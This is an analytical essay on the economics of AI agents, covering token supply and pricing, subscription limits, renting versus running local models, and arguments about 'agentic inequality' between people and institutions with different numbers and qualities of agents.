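The newest models don't follow this pattern. An agent may call the model 20 to 100 times for one task, so the task's cost can rise even as the price per token falls. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year, much more slowly than demand. It expects large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Those small models will keep improving, so people would not necessarily lose anything they can do now, but they would be using weaker models than the companies that can pay for the largest ones.

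During a shortage, subscribers may face tighter limits instead of higher prices. Epoch AI notes that the main subscriptions have mostly kept their prices while companies have added more expensive plans, such as OpenAI's $200 plan. To manage demand, Anthropic has cut quotas at peak hours and rewarded people for using its models at other times. Large customers can reserve capacity by contract, but subscribers usually have to accept whatever limits apply that month.

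Providers can also decide which agents may use a subscription. In March 2026, Anthropic restricted the use of Claude subscriptions in open agent platforms such as OpenClaw. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) advised affected users to rent an open-weight model such as GLM-5, or run Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B on a computer with 32 GB of memory. Hugging Face sells access to open-weight models, so it had a reason to make switching look easy.

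Switching was probably fairly easy for many OpenClaw users, because they kept their conversation history and tools and only had to connect another model. Their agents probably became weaker, since open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Someone switching from a hosted agent might have to rebuild everything.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) points out that some people are likely to depend on agents more than others. People who can't afford a lawyer or an accountant may rely on an agent for that work, and so suffer more when the service gets worse or stops. Renting gives them a much better model than a laptop could run, but only for as long as the provider allows it.

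Renting therefore has a clear price advantage but gives the user less control. A split agent that keeps a local model in reserve avoids some of the risk, and may be the best choice for someone with a good enough computer.

### One agent against many

Sharp and colleagues argue that unequal access to agents could cause a new kind of inequality. They compare people and organizations by whether they have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. Earlier technologies, such as computers, also spread unevenly, but a person still had to operate each one. A company with a million agents is closer to having a million employees than a million computers, and its agents may bargain with a customer's single agent.

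Some evidence supports the concern about quality. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early studies in which the less capable agent predictably lost out in negotiations. But one of the works cited is *Agentic Inequality* itself, a mainly conceptual paper, so the evidence is thinner than the list of citations suggests.

A person with a weaker model is at a disadvantage in negotiations regardless of the number of agents, but could avoid this by renting a strong model for an hour. Showing that the number of agents matters requires different evidence, and *Agentic Inequality* relies mostly on studies of how groups of agents perform on a shared task. In some of these, adding agents improved results, especially on harder tasks. In others, the gains shrank quickly because the agents were too alike and repeated each other's work.

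A simple calculation shows when more agents help. Suppose each agent has a probability *p* of solving a problem, the agents work independently, and someone can recognize a correct solution. The chance that at least one of *n* agents succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance that one agent succeeds | 1 agent | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
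| 30% | 30% | 97% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |

Booking a train or filling in a tax form is like the first row of the table, because one competent agent usually succeeds and 10,000 could hardly do better. Searching for an unknown flaw in a bank's software is more like the last row, because a person with one agent would almost certainly miss a flaw that an attacker with 10,000 would almost certainly find. Real agents often make the same mistakes as one another, so large groups would do less well than the table shows.

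Dividing a single project among many agents also has limits. Epoch AI's head of economics, Philip Trammell, argues that models of technological growth overlook how hard it is to divide research among many "virtual researchers" and combine their results. A company that assigned a thousand agents to one customer's complaint would face the same difficulty.

Most institutions also have to spread their agents over many people. An insurer with a million agents and a million open claims has one agent per claim. It can assign more agents to a claim worth millions of dollars, and it can apply what it learns from one customer to the next. But on an ordinary claim, the insurer may have no more agents working than the customer does.

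The number of agents someone can run matters more in settings that many people share. Sharp and colleagues warn that a well-funded group could use coordinated agents to overwhelm a public consultation or run large influence campaigns. One person's comment, however well written, could easily get lost among 100,000 generated ones. Agents could cause similar problems wherever people wait in line, for example by booking all the available appointments and reselling them.

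A company could also use its agents to exhaust a customer's allowance. At the low estimate, a $20 subscription covers about 56,000 new input tokens a day. If a company answered a complaint with 100,000 words of documents, or about 133,000 tokens, reading them would use more than two days' allowance. With ten times the allowance, reading them would use about a quarter of a day's allowance. An on-device agent could read them without using any of the allowance, but would be more likely to miss something important.

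A tenant may dispute a large property company's decision to keep part of a deposit. Judging by the compute figures, the company can reply at any hour, use a bigger model and check its arguments many times, while the tenant's agent may stop when it reaches a usage limit. These figures can't be used to predict who will get the money, because that depends on what the lease says, whether the tenant took photographs on moving in, and whether the company or an independent tribunal decides. Once the tenant's agent has found the relevant law and submitted the photographs, a thousand more agents working for the company may not change the result.

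Agents may even reduce the advantages institutions already have. A company has always been able to employ more lawyers and clerks than its customers can. A person with one competent agent can now contest a charge that previously wasn't worth the time. Sharp and colleagues expect that agents could also compare prices, detect deceptive offers and claim benefits that people don't know about. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* considers it an open question whether unequal agents are worse than existing inequality, and argues that people could use agents to escape much of the power online platforms have over them.

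That paper discusses proposals to protect people with weaker agents, including a guaranteed basic service and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials would help most in markets where people can choose whom to deal with. A patient who finds the hospital's billing agent too capable usually can't refuse to deal with it.

Sharp and colleagues discuss a stronger version of the guaranteed service, called universal basic agency, which would entitle everyone to an agent good enough to be useful. They warn that a government relying on one provider could weaken competition and have trouble switching later.

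The fleet estimates give a rough idea of how much compute such a guarantee would need. If all 8.2 billion people used one agent for an hour a day, spread evenly over the day, about 340 million agents would be running at any moment. Running them with DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300s would take about 15 million H100e, less than a third of all the AI compute sold by December 2026. Running them with today's top closed models would take 170 to 860 million H100e, at least three times as much as the world has.
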